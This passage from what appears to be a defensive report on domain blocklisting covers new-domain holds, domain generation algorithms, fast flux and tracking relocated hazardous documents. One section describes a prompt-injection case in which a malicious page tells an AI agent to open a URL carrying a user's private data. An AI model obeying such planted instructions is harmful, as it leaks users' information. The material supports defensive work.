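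The system reportedly detected campaigns a median of eight days before JPCERT/CC's analysts. It cannot have done so as the campaigns happened, because it used a language model version from April 2025, after the last campaign in the data. The eight days presumably show what the rules would have caught in older scan records. An operator should expect less from live use, where many of those records do not exist yet.

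### Detection at the moment of registration

A registry can act before a site has any content, and it often has registrants' contact details that outsiders cannot see. *BadDomains* (Seweryn, Białczak and Chytry-Trzeciak, 2026) describes a system that scores new registrations under Poland's .pl domain every two hours. It uses 224 features, such as whether the postal address is plausible, whether the phone number appeared in an earlier phishing case and how closely the name resembles a well-known brand. Analysts at CERT Polska, the national incident response team, review every domain the system flags before anybody blocks it.

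Seweryn and colleagues tested the system on registrations from September 2023 to March 2024, and it had an F1 score of 0.79. This score runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of phishing domains caught. A simple search for brand names and suspicious words scored 0.04, so that kind of search is almost useless on its own, even for phishing.

In the first 132 days of live operation, from late November 2024, the score fell to 0.17. Phishing had dropped from 0.85% of new .pl domains to 0.15%, and when phishing is rarer, a larger share of flags are false alarms. The drop in phishing explains only part of the lower score. If 79% of the system's flags had originally been correct and it had caught 79% of phishing domains, that drop alone would have reduced the score to about 0.5.

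The criminals had also moved to other top-level domains. The share of .pl domains on CERT Polska's warning list fell from 14.4% to 3.2%, while the number of domains added each day rose slightly. Seweryn and colleagues cannot say why they moved, but suspect that close cooperation between CERT Polska and the registry made .pl harder to abuse. Within .pl, criminals more often put the brand name in a subdomain, which a registry cannot see. In response, the team added such cases to the training data and adjusted the score at which the system flags a domain.

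### Finding a copied or relocated technical document

Most of these methods depend on criminals buying names in quantity, reusing servers or imitating brands. Someone who republishes a technical document does not have to do any of these things. Suppose archive.example is on the blocklist, and a reader saves one of its documents and posts it on notes.example, a personal site that is four years old. No new name enters a zone file, and nothing in the registration record connects the two sites.

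The clues are better if the owner of the listed site moves it to a new name. Measurements for technical documents seem to be lacking, so these comparisons follow from how each method works:

| Clue | The owner moves the site | Somebody else copies a document |
|---|---|---|
| New name in a zone file or certificate log | Visible, but looks like any other new name | Visible only if the copy gets a new domain |
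| Registrar and registration date | Registrar may match, date will not | No link |
| Servers, name servers, certificates | Match if the owner keeps the same host | No link |
| Folder and file names | Usually survive | Often survive |
| Text of the document | Survives | Survives |
| Links and redirects | Old site may point to the new one | Forums and reading lists may link to the copy |

*PhishLumos* offers some indirect evidence for the clues based on content. Its strongest category of campaign includes pages that share server addresses and have matching content hashes, which are short codes computed from a page's content that match when the content is identical. In another case, scanners were redirected to a harmless site, but an unusual string in the page address led to 540 more addresses. Neither clue requires the domain names to look alike.

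Documents are harder to match than phishing pages, which criminals often produce from ready-made kits. Converting a document to another file format changes its hash. A more robust method is to split the text into short overlapping runs of words and count how many two documents share, as search engines have long done to find near-duplicates. This still finds a match after small edits or reformatting, but not after translation.

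The operator also needs pages to compare. Chiba and colleagues searched urlscan.io, which stores past website scans, but people are unlikely to submit an ordinary-looking technical page to it. Fetching the home page of every new domain is feasible, since it requires only three or four fetches a second, but it would miss documents deeper in a site and every copy on an older domain. Searching a general web index for distinctive passages would find both.

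Following links is a plausible method, but less evidence supports it. One *PhishLumos* rule used recorded redirects to find 281 further phishing pages. This shows that redirects can connect domains with unrelated names, but not how often forums or reading lists point to a relocated document. Links work equally well for old domains and for country endings without public zone files, and they lead to the copies that readers are most likely to find. For a weapons-relevant source list, regular text searches and checks of pages that link to listed sites would probably find more copies than a feed of new domains. The feed would mainly help when an owner moves a whole site but keeps the same servers.

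## Deciding what to do with domains too new to judge

An operator who watches new registrations soon has a long queue of domains that host no content yet. An empty page is not grounds for listing a domain, but some of these domains will be used to steal card numbers within hours. Whoever runs the enforcement point needs a default rule for handling domains until there is evidence to judge them.

There are four common defaults. An enforcement point can let the page load and log the visit, so that staff can trace who was exposed if the domain later turns out to be malicious. It can show a warning that the user may click past. It can also hold the domain for a fixed time, or block every unfamiliar domain until somebody approves it.

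Approving every domain is impractical for general browsing. If each name took one minute to review, checking the generic domains registered in a single day would take about 485 people an eight-hour shift. The method suits machines that need only a few destinations. NIST, the US standards institute, suggests a similar approach for industrial equipment and connected devices in its current advice on running DNS, the *Secure Domain Name System (DNS) Deployment Guide* (2026). These devices should reach only the systems they need.

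Warnings are easier to show in a browser than in a resolver. NIST explains that resolvers that block names generally answer as if the name did not exist. A user who tries to visit a held domain may therefore think the site is broken or the address is misspelt.

### Spamhaus's one-day hold

Spamhaus's Zero Reputation Domain list is a short hold for new domains and those that have just become active. According to Spamhaus' *Premium Feeds*, it contains recently registered and previously dormant domains, each listed for only 24 hours. Nobody has to find anything wrong with a domain before it is listed, and its removal is automatic.

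*Newly registered domains* (Branagh, 2016) gave the company's reasoning: legitimate organisations rarely start using a domain straight after registering it, so a day's delay does them little harm and gives analysts time to check the domain. The list began as a mail filter, and Spamhaus later added it to its feeds for DNS firewalls, which block lookups of listed names.

The evidence that the list works is thin. Branagh quotes a British email security company that tried it before its release and saw about a third less spam reach its content scanner. The company also reported that on a typical day the list caught around 20% to 30% of spam that no other list had caught. These figures are one customer's impression from ten years ago, chosen by the seller, and they don't include a count of legitimate mail rejected.

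Some legitimate mail is certainly blocked because its domain is new. Spam Resource (2023), a blog about email delivery, describes messages that bounced because the sender's domain was on Spamhaus's list of new domains. Any provider that uses the full set of Spamhaus filters will reject mail from a domain less than 24 hours old. Waiting a day solves the problem, but a new business may not know that. Mail administrators can also soften the rule by adjusting how their filter treats the list's response codes, as a Spamhaus engineer explains in a mailing-list reply, *RBLs for domain registrations in past 24 hours* (Alfieri, 2020).

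### Palo Alto Networks' 32 days

The security company Palo Alto Networks recommends a much longer hold. *Newly Registered Domains*, published in 2019 by its research team, Unit 42, defines a domain as new for 32 days after registration or a change of ownership. Unit 42 advises companies to block such domains, or at least to set up alerts for visits to them. It chose 32 days because its analysis showed this to be the best window for catching malicious domains, but the article gives no figures for other lengths.

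One of its examples shows why the length of the hold matters. Somebody registered a domain for a fake Netflix login page on 4 July 2019. Traffic to it began on 6 July, and the page stayed active until 17 July. A 24-hour hold would have ended before the first visit, a seven-day hold would have covered about half of the active period, and a 32-day hold would have covered all of it.

Unit 42 supports its advice by reporting that over 70% of new domains are malicious, suspicious or "not safe for work", but only 1.27% were malicious, meaning that they hosted malware or phishing pages or were used to control infected machines. The suspicious group includes parked domains and domains with too little content to classify, and most domains fit one of those descriptions in their first weeks. A bakery that registered a domain yesterday and has not built its site would count towards the 70%. The "not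 safe for work" group includes gambling and adult sites, which an employer may want to block for other reasons.

Rose and Aaron's estimate that 10% to 20% of new domains are malicious lies between these two figures because it measures something else. They counted names on blocklists, which also cover spam and other fraud, and they allowed months for each domain's purpose to become clear. Unit 42's better argument is its comparison with popular sites. New domains were about 18 times as likely to be malicious as the 10,000 most visited domains, of which 0.07% were malicious.

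Official guidance does not specify how long a hold should last. NIST recommends protective DNS (resolvers that refuse to look up harmful names) wherever technically feasible, but its chapter on the subject sets no minimum age for a domain. *Selecting Protective DNS*, earlier advice from two US security agencies, says some services can warn about or block whole categories of site.

Australia's *Gateway Technology Guides* (2022, last updated July 2025) come closer to endorsing age-based blocking. One case study describes a web proxy that blocks new domains along with known malicious sites. An attack still gets past the proxy because the harmful file is on the website of a trusted partner that the organisation had exempted from scanning.

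### How many malicious domains a hold would catch

Mashood and Nabeel collected the largest recent set of domain ages, covering 1.52 million domains that VirusTotal first recorded between January and May 2026 and that at least five of its scanning engines flagged. They classed 89.3% as attacker-created. The rest were either popular sites or at least three years old, which they took as signs of a compromised legitimate site.

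Usable creation dates were available for 1.16 million of the attacker-created domains. A one-day hold would still have been in force when 7.4% of these were first detected, a one-week hold for 29.9%, and a 60-day hold for half. A hold would have to last 403 days to reach 90%. These figures leave out domains that attackers kept for three years, because those were classified as compromised.

If a domain is detected during its hold, the hold can protect users until an ordinary blocklist entry takes over. Otherwise, users are exposed from the end of the hold until somebody lists the domain. The hold may still have prevented some visits, because domains are first used before they are detected. More than 7.4% of these domains must have been in use on their first day. Mashood and Nabeel have no data on first use, but Oest and colleagues found an average delay of nearly nine hours between first victim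 and detection, which gives a rough idea of the gap. That delay is more than a third of a one-day hold but a negligible part of a two-month one.

There is also an error in the other direction, because Mashood and Nabeel date detection from VirusTotal's first record of a domain, and some engines may have flagged it only later. A hold could then expire before any blocklist listed the domain.

Estimates of how many phishing domains are newly registered vary widely. In the DNS Research Federation's sample from about 2022, 39% of domains were on the OpenPhish list within a day of registration. In *PhiShark2026*, Çolhak, Demirkıran and colleagues (2026) scanned phishing pages from OpenPhish and a Turkish government list between April and August 2026, and only 21.0% of the domains were at most seven days old. Criminals' habits may have changed, but the newer sample also includes old, hacked sites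 and measures a domain's age when scanned rather than when listed.

The 21.0% covers only sites with their own domain. Of the 33,387 phishing scans, 15,086 were of pages on free hosting services, where the registered domain belongs to the host and may be decades old. If domains without a usable creation date resemble the others, a seven-day hold would have applied to about 12% of all phishing pages scanned.

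Domain age is still a strong clue. Çolhak and colleagues compared simple phishing pages with similarly simple harmless ones, and age separated the two groups better than any other feature in that test. In roughly 92% of pairs, the phishing site had the younger domain. Across the whole sample, 91.5% of harmless domains were over five years old. But the harmless sites came from a ranking of the web's ten million most authoritative domains, which includes few new sites. Anyone deciding which new domains to hold has to tell a week-old phishing site from a week-old bakery site, and age cannot distinguish the two.

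Counting domains is also a poor measure of the harm prevented. The median attacker-created domain in Mashood and Nabeel's data had 493 recorded lookups, while the busiest 1% had more than 91,000 each. A short hold would prevent much more harm than its 7.4% suggests if the busiest domains tend to be those that criminals use immediately, but the paper does not break lookups down by domain age.

### What a hold costs

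Rose and Aaron counted 85 million generic registrations in 2025, or about 233,000 a day. If new names arrive at a steady rate, the number on hold at any moment is that daily figure multiplied by the length of the hold in days. If 10% to 20% of them are malicious, the other 80% to 90% are harmless.

| Length of hold | Attacker-created domains detected before it ends | All names on hold | Harmless names on hold |
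|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 7.4% | 233,000 | 186,000 to 210,000 |
| 7 days | 29.9% | 1.6 million | 1.3 to 1.5 million |
| 30 days | Between 30% and 50% | 7.0 million | 5.6 to 6.3 million |
| 60 days | 50% | 14.0 million | 11.2 to 12.6 million |

Each extra day of holding new domains adds another 233,000 names but catches fewer malicious ones. The first day accounts for 7.4% of the attacker-created domains. The rest of the first week adds about 3.8 percentage points a day, and the time from then to day 60 adds less than 0.4 a day. These numbers support blocking outright for a day or a week and only warning after that.

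Most of the harmless domains on hold have no visitors, so blocking them inconveniences no one. The hold does affect people who start using a domain at once, perhaps for a product launch, a conference or a personal site. An administrator can easily find out how often that happens on a given network by logging visits to new domains for a month and reviewing them before blocking anything. The table leaves out country-code endings, so a hold that covers them would affect more domains.

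DNSFilter, which sells this kind of blocking, warns that even if 80% of phishing domains are new, it does not follow that anything like 80% of new domains are used for phishing. SecurityBrief Australia argues against blanket rules. It says a new domain under a cheap, loosely supervised top-level domain deserves closer scrutiny but not automatic rejection, because false alarms wear down analysts' trust in their tools. Unit 42, by contrast, supports blanket rules and would even block entire top-level domains that criminals favour.

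An operator can make holds less disruptive by setting their length according to what else is known about each domain. Mashood and Nabeel found that 77.9% of attacker-created domains belonged to a batch of at least five with the same registrar and creation date. This test is loose, and much weaker than Rose and Aaron's ten-minute rule, since a large registrar may sell names to many unconnected criminals on the same day. But if one domain in a tight group turns out to be malicious while the others are still on hold, the operator can extend the hold on those and release domains outside the group on time.

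Temporary holds on new domains do little against long-lived technical content. If a site stays up for two years, a 30-day hold covers about 4% of its life, probably when it has the fewest readers. The hold is useful only if somebody uses that time to check whether the new site copies one already on the blocklist.

### Attackers who wait

A simple hold does not stop the criminals Rose and Aaron describe, who leave domains unused for months. The 60-day median age in Mashood and Nabeel's data fits that account, although slow detection must explain some of that age. Cyber Security News' *Researchers Hunted Malicious Stockpiled Domains Analyzing DNS Records* describes attackers who stockpile unused names for later campaigns.

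Liu, Li and Xu (2021) give more detailed evidence in *Strategically Aged Domain Detection*. The attackers behind SolarWinds, a spying campaign that reached its targets through a compromised software supplier, registered their main control domain in 2018. It stayed nearly idle for two years, until attack traffic began in March 2020 and its lookups rose about 165-fold. Two domains used by the Pegasus phone spyware dated from 2019 and had around 15 lookups a day until 18 July 2021, when traffic rose 56-fold. Any practical hold counted from registration would have ended before traffic to these domains rose.

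A sudden jump in traffic is a clue that a domain may be malicious, because a legitimate new service usually grows gradually. Liu and colleagues built a detector that ranks domains by DNS traffic, treating the bottom three quarters as dormant and the top 5% as highly active. It flags any domain that quickly becomes highly active after a long dormancy. In September 2021 it flagged about 26,000 domains a day.

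Only 3.8% of the flagged domains were malicious, so blocking all of them would mostly have affected harmless sites. The article describes this rate as three times that of new domains, but the two rates count different things. The 3.8% includes unwanted software and any domain that even one VirusTotal vendor had flagged, while the 1.27% for new domains came from Palo Alto's own, narrower categories. The detector works better for choosing domains to inspect. When the team kept only domains that also produced a burst of machine-generated subdomains, about two suspicious ones a day remained.

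Another option is to start the hold when a domain comes into use. Spamhaus does this in part by including dormant domains that become active. Unit 42 concedes that a detector limited to new registrations misses aged domains, and proposes checking a domain again when it starts to carry traffic. Unit 42 says that every hour its system identifies domains with no previously recorded traffic and passes them on for analysis. This works on domains that have had no traffic at all. Infected machines had contacted the SolarWinds domain at intervals, so only a rule based on sudden traffic growth would have flagged it in 2020.

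The *Gateway technology guides* warn that attackers can also take over an expired name and receive visitors who had bookmarked the old site. To prevent this, NIST advises organisations to keep retired domains registered for a while, according to Help Net Security's *NIST updates its DNS security guidance for the first time*. Under the 32-day definition, a domain counts as new again when its ownership changes. This rule is easy to apply when a name has lapsed and somebody registers it again, because it gets a new creation date. A private sale is harder to detect because most registration records now hide the owner's name.

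Waiting also has drawbacks for criminals. They have to pay for names in advance, and a registrar or researcher may find the whole batch through one malicious domain before the criminals use the rest. Ten years after Spamhaus introduced its hold, three in ten attacker-created domains are still detected within a week of registration, so many attackers evidently don't wait. A hold therefore still protects against the many careless or hurried attackers, but does little against a patient spy agency.

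### Delaying the domain itself

Paul Vixie, one of the engineers who developed DNS, proposed a cooling-off period before a new domain name starts working for anyone, according to Dark Reading's 2018 article *'Short, Brutal Lives'*. Names can go live less than a minute after purchase, and Vixie argued that holding them back for minutes, hours or up to a week would allow time to check for known spammers and other bad actors.

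His company, Farsight Security, had followed 23.8 million new domains under 936 endings for six months. Within seven days 9.3% had "died", which could mean that a blocklist had added them or that a registrar or hosting company had removed them. The median lifetime of the domains that died was 4 hours and 16 minutes. Blocklists added 6.7% of all the new domains, most of them within an hour. Registrars and hosting companies took three days or more to remove malicious domains.

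These figures support a short delay better than a long one. Where blocklists need only an hour to recognise a domain, a cooling-off period of a few hours would give them enough time. It would also protect people whose software uses no blocklist, which a hold at the enforcement point cannot do. But every honest buyer would have to wait, and a registry that imposed the delay alone could lose sales to its competitors. Vixie's proposal does not seem to have become general practice. Sommese and colleagues found many names in certificate logs within 45 minutes of registration, and a domain normally has to work before its owner can get a certificate. That would be unlikely if registries generally delayed new domains by several hours.

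### Checking whether an address is already known

AI agents can apply a different test of newness, based on whether anyone has seen the page before. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) describes a check on URLs that ChatGPT and its agents fetch automatically. OpenAI built it to prevent data leaks. A malicious page can instruct an agent to open a URL containing private information, such as the user's email address, which whoever runs the destination server can then read in its logs.

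The check uses an independent index of the web, which a crawler builds from public pages without access to users' conversations. If the exact address is in the index, it is unlikely to contain one user's secrets, so the agent may open it. If not, the system treats the address as unverified and either tells the agent to try another site or warns the user and waits for explicit approval.

OpenAI considered a list of trusted sites but found it insufficient because many reputable sites redirect visitors, so an attacker could use one to send the agent to a hostile domain. Strict lists would also produce frequent warnings, which people learn to click through.

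In practice, the check holds a page until the crawler finds it, however long that takes. This covers some cases that domain age cannot. A phishing page put on a free host or a hacked site this morning is probably missing from the index, even if the domain is 20 years old. But a page the crawler has already found passes the check, even if its domain is a day old and its content is harmful. OpenAI says the check does not show that a page is trustworthy or safe.

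For a weapons-relevant source list, the check could therefore delay an agent's access to a new copy of a listed document, but not to a well-known page that has been public for years. The delay would inconvenience users less than a browser hold does, because an agent that cannot open one page can often find the same harmless information on another. An operator could use that time to compare the new page with documents already on the list, provided the agent's developer reports unverified addresses to the list's maintainer.

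## Handling generated names and hosting that keeps changing

A blocklist entry for a harmful domain becomes useless once the operator switches to another name. Some malware uses a built-in domain generation algorithm (DGA) to switch names every day without a message from its operator. Other operators keep one name and change the machines behind it every few minutes. Generated names can overwhelm a domain blocklist, but changing the machines behind a name causes much less trouble, as long as the list holds names rather than network addresses.

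### How a domain generation algorithm works

If malware gets its instructions through a single fixed domain, defenders who find that domain can cut off every infected machine they protect with one blocklist entry. Some malware therefore contains a rule that turns a value called the seed, often based on the date, into a list of candidate domains. If the seed changes daily, every infected machine that runs the rule on 5 May gets the same list, and on 6 May they all get a new one. The criminal runs the same rule, registers one of the names and connects it to a server. The machines work through the list, getting an error for each name that nobody has registered, until they reach the server and receive their instructions.

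A criminal using generated domain names needs only one working name a day, while defenders have to deal with all the candidates. But every infected machine carries a copy of the rule that generates the names, so researchers who capture the malware and work out the rule can compute the lists for weeks or months ahead. A blocklist can then include a harmful domain before anybody has registered it.

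### Conficker and its 50,000 names a day

Conficker, a worm that began spreading between Windows computers in November 2008, infected at least five million machines by most estimates. Its first version generated 250 names a day under five top-level domains, and its second version used eight top-level domains. *Conficker Summary and Review* (Piscitello, 2010), written by a member of ICANN's security staff, says the security firm Support Intelligence registered 500 of these names a day with its own money. CircleID's *The Story of Conficker and Industry Response* (2009) puts the cost at thousands of dollars a day, with no foreseeable end.

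In February 2009, researchers, Microsoft, ICANN and several registries formed what became the Conficker Working Group. ICANN waived its fees, and the registries themselves began to block the names. According to The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a review for the US Department of Homeland Security, the working group had covered every name Conficker would generate over the next ten days by the time it went public on 12 February.

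Conficker's author responded within weeks. From 1 April, a new version, which researchers labelled C or D depending on how they counted, would generate 50,000 names a day, and each infected machine would try only 500 of them. Microsoft's *The Story of Conficker, part 3* (2009) says the names fell under 110 top-level domains, while the Rendon Group gives both 110 and 116.

The change multiplied the defenders' work by 200:

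250 names × 365 days = 91,250 names a year

50,000 names × 365 days = 18.25 million names a year

The larger total is more than a fifth of the number of generic domains registered in 2025. But the new design also made each name less useful to the worm's author. If each machine picks its 500 names at random, a single registered name is on only 1% of the machines' lists that day. Defenders could therefore tolerate an occasional miss, but missing one name a day for a month would let the author reach 1 − 0.99^30, or about 26%, of the machines.

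A missed name mattered more with the older versions, because every machine tried every name. On 10 and 17 March 2009, the group mistakenly left two names unregistered, and more machines upgraded to the new version. The Rendon Group attributes such misses largely to human error, including mistakes in generating the lists.

The group divided up the work of covering the 50,000 names. Malware analysts computed the lists, and ICANN staff contacted the operators of more than 100 country-code domains and gave each one the names it had to block. Some registries prevented anyone from registering the names, while others pointed them at sinkholes, which are servers that researchers run to record the infected machines that connect. Other members investigated names that were already registered, and the group checked each list again just before the date it applied to. *Conficker*, a news report published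 on InternetNews.com before 1 April, quotes the registry operator Afilias as saying it had blocked over 300,000 names and expected to pass a million that year.

Some country registries refused to act without a court order, and Piscitello points out that even a day's delay can defeat a defence based on daily lists. Still, the Rendon Group reports that the defenders blocked all the names for 1 April, and nothing happened. But the worm had a second update channel, direct connections between infected machines, which used no domain names. A week later, the worm's author sent out another version that way.

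Computed lists can also contain legitimate domains, because sometimes a generated name already belongs to someone. The list for 13 March included a domain owned by Southwest Airlines, and millions of infected machines might have tried to contact it. The airline pointed the domain at a sinkhole before that date. An operator who copied that day's list into a blocklist without checking it would have blocked the airline's domain.

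### Computing names, reading them and watching for failures

Piscitello concludes that blocking names at registries does not scale. A blocklist operator has an easier task than the Conficker group did, because the operator can block names without any registry's cooperation. The list also needs to cover only a few days at a time. At Conficker's rate, a list covering today and two days either side, to allow for computers with wrong clocks, would hold 250,000 names rather than the 18.25 million for a full year.

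Even together, the known algorithms generate a manageable number of names. *DRIFT* (Lee, Jung and Jeong, 2026) uses DGArchive, a German research collection that computes names from the rules found in captured malware. The paper's yearly totals imply about 21 million names for 2025, or 57,000 a day, from all the malware families in the study. Blocking computed names is the best method when an operator can compute them, because it produces almost no errors apart from collisions with existing sites. It cannot help with malware that nobody has captured and analysed.

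When the algorithm is unknown, an operator can look for names that seem machine-made. A random string such as xkqvzjtw looks unlike most names that people choose, and software can learn the difference from millions of examples. The DRIFT detector reads each name both letter by letter and in longer fragments. It first learns how names are usually put together by guessing hidden pieces and restoring scrambled ones, then learns to separate generated names from those of popular websites. Lee, Jung and Jeong trained it on names from 2017 to 2019 and tested it on names from 2020 to 2025, so the test included algorithms that did not exist when it was trained.

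One version of the detector caught 94.7% of the generated names, and 98.6% of the names it flagged were generated. Its overall accuracy was 95.2%, which, with the other two figures, implies a false-positive rate of about 3.6%. That rate is a bigger problem in practice than the test suggests, because nearly three quarters of the test names were generated. If only one name in a hundred on a real network were generated, about four in five flags would be wrong. If the detector were applied to the 300,000 or so new domains that appear each day, it would flag roughly 10,000 harmless ones a day.

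The errors are also more common for some kinds of names than others. Lee, Jung and Jeong found that their detector mistook romanised Chinese names, three-letter names and acronyms for generated ones. One example was the domain of a city transport company in Serbia. Research institutes often use acronyms too, so this kind of detector is likely to make more mistakes on technical sites than on shops.

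Such detectors also lose accuracy quickly. In tests of three earlier designs, models trained on 2017 data missed more and more names in later years. Models trained on 2023 data started well but got worse within a year or two. Retraining helps for a while, but someone first has to notice the decline and label examples of the new names.

An infected machine that tries hundreds of unregistered names produces a burst of failed lookups, which a resolver can count without knowing the rule that generates the names or judging their spelling. The burst shows which machine is infected, and the first successful lookup after it may reveal the working domain, but the malware is already running by then. Lee, Jung and Jeong list cases with no burst. Some malware uses its generated names only after it has lost its main server, and some generates so few that the criminal can afford to register them all. Defenders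 can also remove the signal by pointing names at a sinkhole, because lookups for those names no longer fail.

These methods work best in combination. An operator can block computed names outright after checking for collisions, and use failed lookups to find infected machines. Spelling can help decide which domains to investigate, but these error rates make it poor grounds for blocking them.

### Why names made of ordinary words are harder

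A DGA can also join words from a dictionary. A name such as silverharbour could belong to a hotel, and its letters follow the same patterns as any other English name. A detector strict enough to flag it would also flag the domains of many real businesses.

In *Gravity Falls*, Wong and Hastings (2026) tested four freely available detectors on domains from scam text messages, drawing 3,000 domains from each of four periods. The messages appear to come from one group, which changed how it made names each year.

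| Year | How the group made names | Share caught by the best detector |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Random letters | 91.7% |
| 2023 | Two dictionary words | 4.4% |
| 2024 | Parcel-delivery words, often with random endings | 39.8% |
| 2025 | Toll and government words with random endings | 46.7% |

No detector was best on every type of name. The one that did best on dictionary words caught 91.2% of the random names but less than 1% of the parcel and toll names. Wong and Hastings do not give false-positive rates, so even the detectors with higher catch rates may raise many false alarms. Some of the tools are several years old, and newer ones might do better. DRIFT's overall result is weak evidence on this, because only 15 of its 148 malware families build names from words.

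Context is more useful than spelling for detecting generated names that look ordinary. Unit 42 describes a campaign in which more than 6,000 newly registered domains redirected visitors to names that looked like the output of a dictionary DGA. Its system found them by linking registration records with hosting data and passive DNS, which revealed a pattern that wasn't visible in the individual names.

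### When the operator buys every name

In an ordinary DGA, the malware contains the rule for generating names, and most of the names stay unregistered. Some operators instead run the rule privately and register every name it produces. In *RDGAs*, an article from the security company Infoblox, Barnett calls this a registered DGA. Defenders can't compute the next names from a captured program, and they see no failed lookups because every name is registered. Since nobody has to install anything, operators can also use the names for phishing pages, scams or advertising.

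Buying each name costs money and exposes it in other ways, such as through registration data. Hancitor, a program that installed other malware, used a registered DGA for years. The names in a single sample showed no obvious pattern, but a longer list revealed recurring letter sequences, such as "di" and "ha". In 2018 Infoblox built a statistical model from these sequences and combined it with the group's registration habits and DNS settings. Barnett says this allowed the company to block Hancitor's domains before the campaigns using them began.

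Registrations can also show a campaign's scale. *Infrastructure Patterns in Toll Scam Domains* (Munny, Alam and colleagues, 2025) examines 67,907 fake toll-payment domains verified by the State of Oklahoma. Scammers registered 72.9% of these domains through one provider, and more than half of the total in the first quarter of 2025. A simple model using only registration data predicted with 80.4% accuracy which domains would be suspended. Every domain in that test was a scam, so the result does not show how often such a model would flag a legitimate domain.

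Infoblox found over 2 million domains from registered domain generation algorithms (DGAs) between October 2023 and April 2024, or about 11,000 a day. It sorted them into some 52,000 groups, most of which had no known purpose. The largest network belonged to an operator that Infoblox named Revolver Rabbit, which had registered more than 500,000 domains under .bond alone. Infoblox's *Revolver Rabbit's Million Dollar Masquerade* put the registration fees at over $1 million and concluded that the operator was using the domains to control malware that steals information.

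Barnett's article now includes a correction, because Revolver Rabbit turned out to be an advertising network. The network drops domains its campaigns no longer need, and neither Infoblox nor the network can confirm whether criminals later used the ones found in malware samples. In several samples, the network had already stopped using the domain that the malware contacted. Infoblox evidently identified the domains' common owner correctly but misjudged what the owner was doing.

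A company that dislikes mass advertising may still want to block all 500,000 names. But a malware blocklist needs evidence of malware, and a naming pattern shows only that the same software probably produced the names. Barnett argues that automated detection is the only workable defence, because criminals can register tens of thousands of names in a day while researchers may need months to understand one group. Infoblox sells such detection, but the argument about speed is sound. Software can temporarily block the whole group, and staff can check a sample before making the entries permanent.

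### Fast flux

Fast flux keeps a domain name the same while changing the machines behind it. The US cybersecurity agency CISA (2025) announced a joint advisory on the technique on 3 April 2025 with the National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and agencies from Australia, Canada and New Zealand. The advisory, NSA's *Fast Flux* (2025), describes two forms.

In single flux, one domain points to a large, rotating set of network addresses, usually those of hijacked computers that pass traffic on to a hidden server. A typical fast flux domain changes its address every three to five minutes and may use hundreds in a day. In double flux, the name servers that give out those addresses also change frequently, so defenders cannot stop the rotation by shutting down one name server.

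A list of network addresses cannot keep up with hosting that changes this quickly. If an enforcement point refreshes its list every hour, the entries are half an hour old on average, even with instant detection. A domain that changes its address every five minutes has changed six times in that period. Many of the listed addresses also belong to people whose computers criminals have hijacked, so the entries may block bystanders. The advisory quotes one hosting provider that advertised to customers that blocklists would catch the disposable relays instead of the customers' own servers.

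A domain blocklist still works when a domain's hosting keeps changing, because the enforcement point checks the name before it connects to any address. One entry covers every machine the domain has used or will use, even if its name servers change too. The entry fails only if software connects directly to a network address, or if the operator stops using the name.

Fast flux can also help identify domains to list. The advisory suggests looking for short times-to-live, many different addresses, and servers scattered across unrelated places. Content delivery networks, which serve popular websites from many machines, produce similar patterns for legitimate reasons. The agencies recommend exempting known content delivery networks, but admit that it remains difficult to distinguish such networks from fast flux quickly. They also warn organisations not to assume that a protective DNS provider blocks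 fast flux automatically.

It is unclear how common fast flux is among phishing domains, partly because the main study gives conflicting figures. In their introduction, Lim and colleagues report that 64.3% of phishing domains update their DNS records frequently, which they link to fast flux. But in their detailed results, 21.4% of domains had any change, and the median interval was 125 days. Only 117 of the 2,550 maliciously registered domains they examined (4.6%) changed their records, and they conclude that the tactic is uncommon in that group.

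The lower figures are more believable. The team queried each domain every 30 minutes between June and October 2024, so a domain that moved every five minutes would have shown a different address at almost every check. Among the individual changes the researchers examined, a common cause was a switch of DNS provider. Only 2.1% of the domains had a time-to-live under a minute. About a quarter had one under an hour, but so do many ordinary sites. Fast flux therefore seems to be a specialist technique, and a phishing blocklist can probably handle it by listing domain names.

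### Choosing what to list

A blocklist entry can cover a single page, a host such as files.example.com, a whole registered domain, or everything that uses a particular name server or network address. A broader entry is harder to evade but more likely to block unrelated sites.

| Unit listed | What can escape the entry | What the entry can block by mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Page | The same content under a new file name or folder | Very little |
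| Host | Content on another host under the same domain | Harmless pages on that host |
| Registered domain | Content that moves to a new domain | Other customers of a shared host, or the rest of a hacked site |
| Name server | Domains that switch DNS provider | Unrelated domains with the same provider |
| Network address | Sites that switch machines | Other sites on the machine, and whoever uses the address next |

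A sensible default is to list the largest unit that the person responsible for the harm controls alone. If a fraudster bought the domain, that unit is the registered domain and every host under it. The owner can create more hosts for free, so listing them individually would always lag behind. In 2024, the group that Wong and Hastings followed began splitting familiar words between the host name and the domain, which gave it many convincing names from each domain it bought.

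On a free hosting service, each customer may control only one host, such as shop123.freehost.example, so the operator should list that host rather than the whole service. Mozilla's Public Suffix List, a public list of domain endings under which unrelated people can register names, helps software tell customers' hosts apart because it includes many hosting services. If a service gives customers folders instead of hosts, the operator must list the folder or page to block one customer without blocking the others.

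A compromised site has a legitimate owner, so the best entry is usually the page or folder that the intruder added. Such an entry works only where the full web address is available, as it is in browsers and agents' page-fetching tools. A resolver receives only the host name, so it must block the whole host or nothing. An intruder who can add one page can add another, so if new harmful pages keep appearing, blocking the host until the owner repairs it may be justified.

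Many hazardous technical documents probably present the same choice as a hacked site, between listing the whole domain and listing a single page. Listing a whole university domain to stop one document would block far too much, but an entry for the document's page fails as soon as an administrator reorganises the folders. The page entry is still the better choice, though somebody has to check now and then that it still points to the document. If most of a site consists of hazardous material, it is better to list its registered domain.

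When a listed site moves to a new name, the list needs a new entry. Blocking the site's old server might catch the move automatically, but only if the owner keeps using that server. The risk of blocking unrelated sites depends on the host. Lim and colleagues found that 96.6% of the phishing domains in their hosting analysis were on Amazon's networks, which also serve many ordinary businesses. Munny and colleagues found that suspended toll-scam domains were concentrated on a few networks and often shared addresses, so a shared server is still a good reason to inspect a domain. To find a relocated site, the operator can watch passive DNS for new names at the old address and inspect them. Blocking the address makes sense only if nobody else uses the server.

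### Sites that have to tell readers where they went

Malware that uses a DGA needs no announcement of new domains because it and its operator generate the names from the same rule. Readers of a technical site have no such rule, so if its owner moves it, they have to learn the new name from a redirect, a forum post, a mailing list or a search engine. A defender can learn it by watching the same places, often without having to predict anything.

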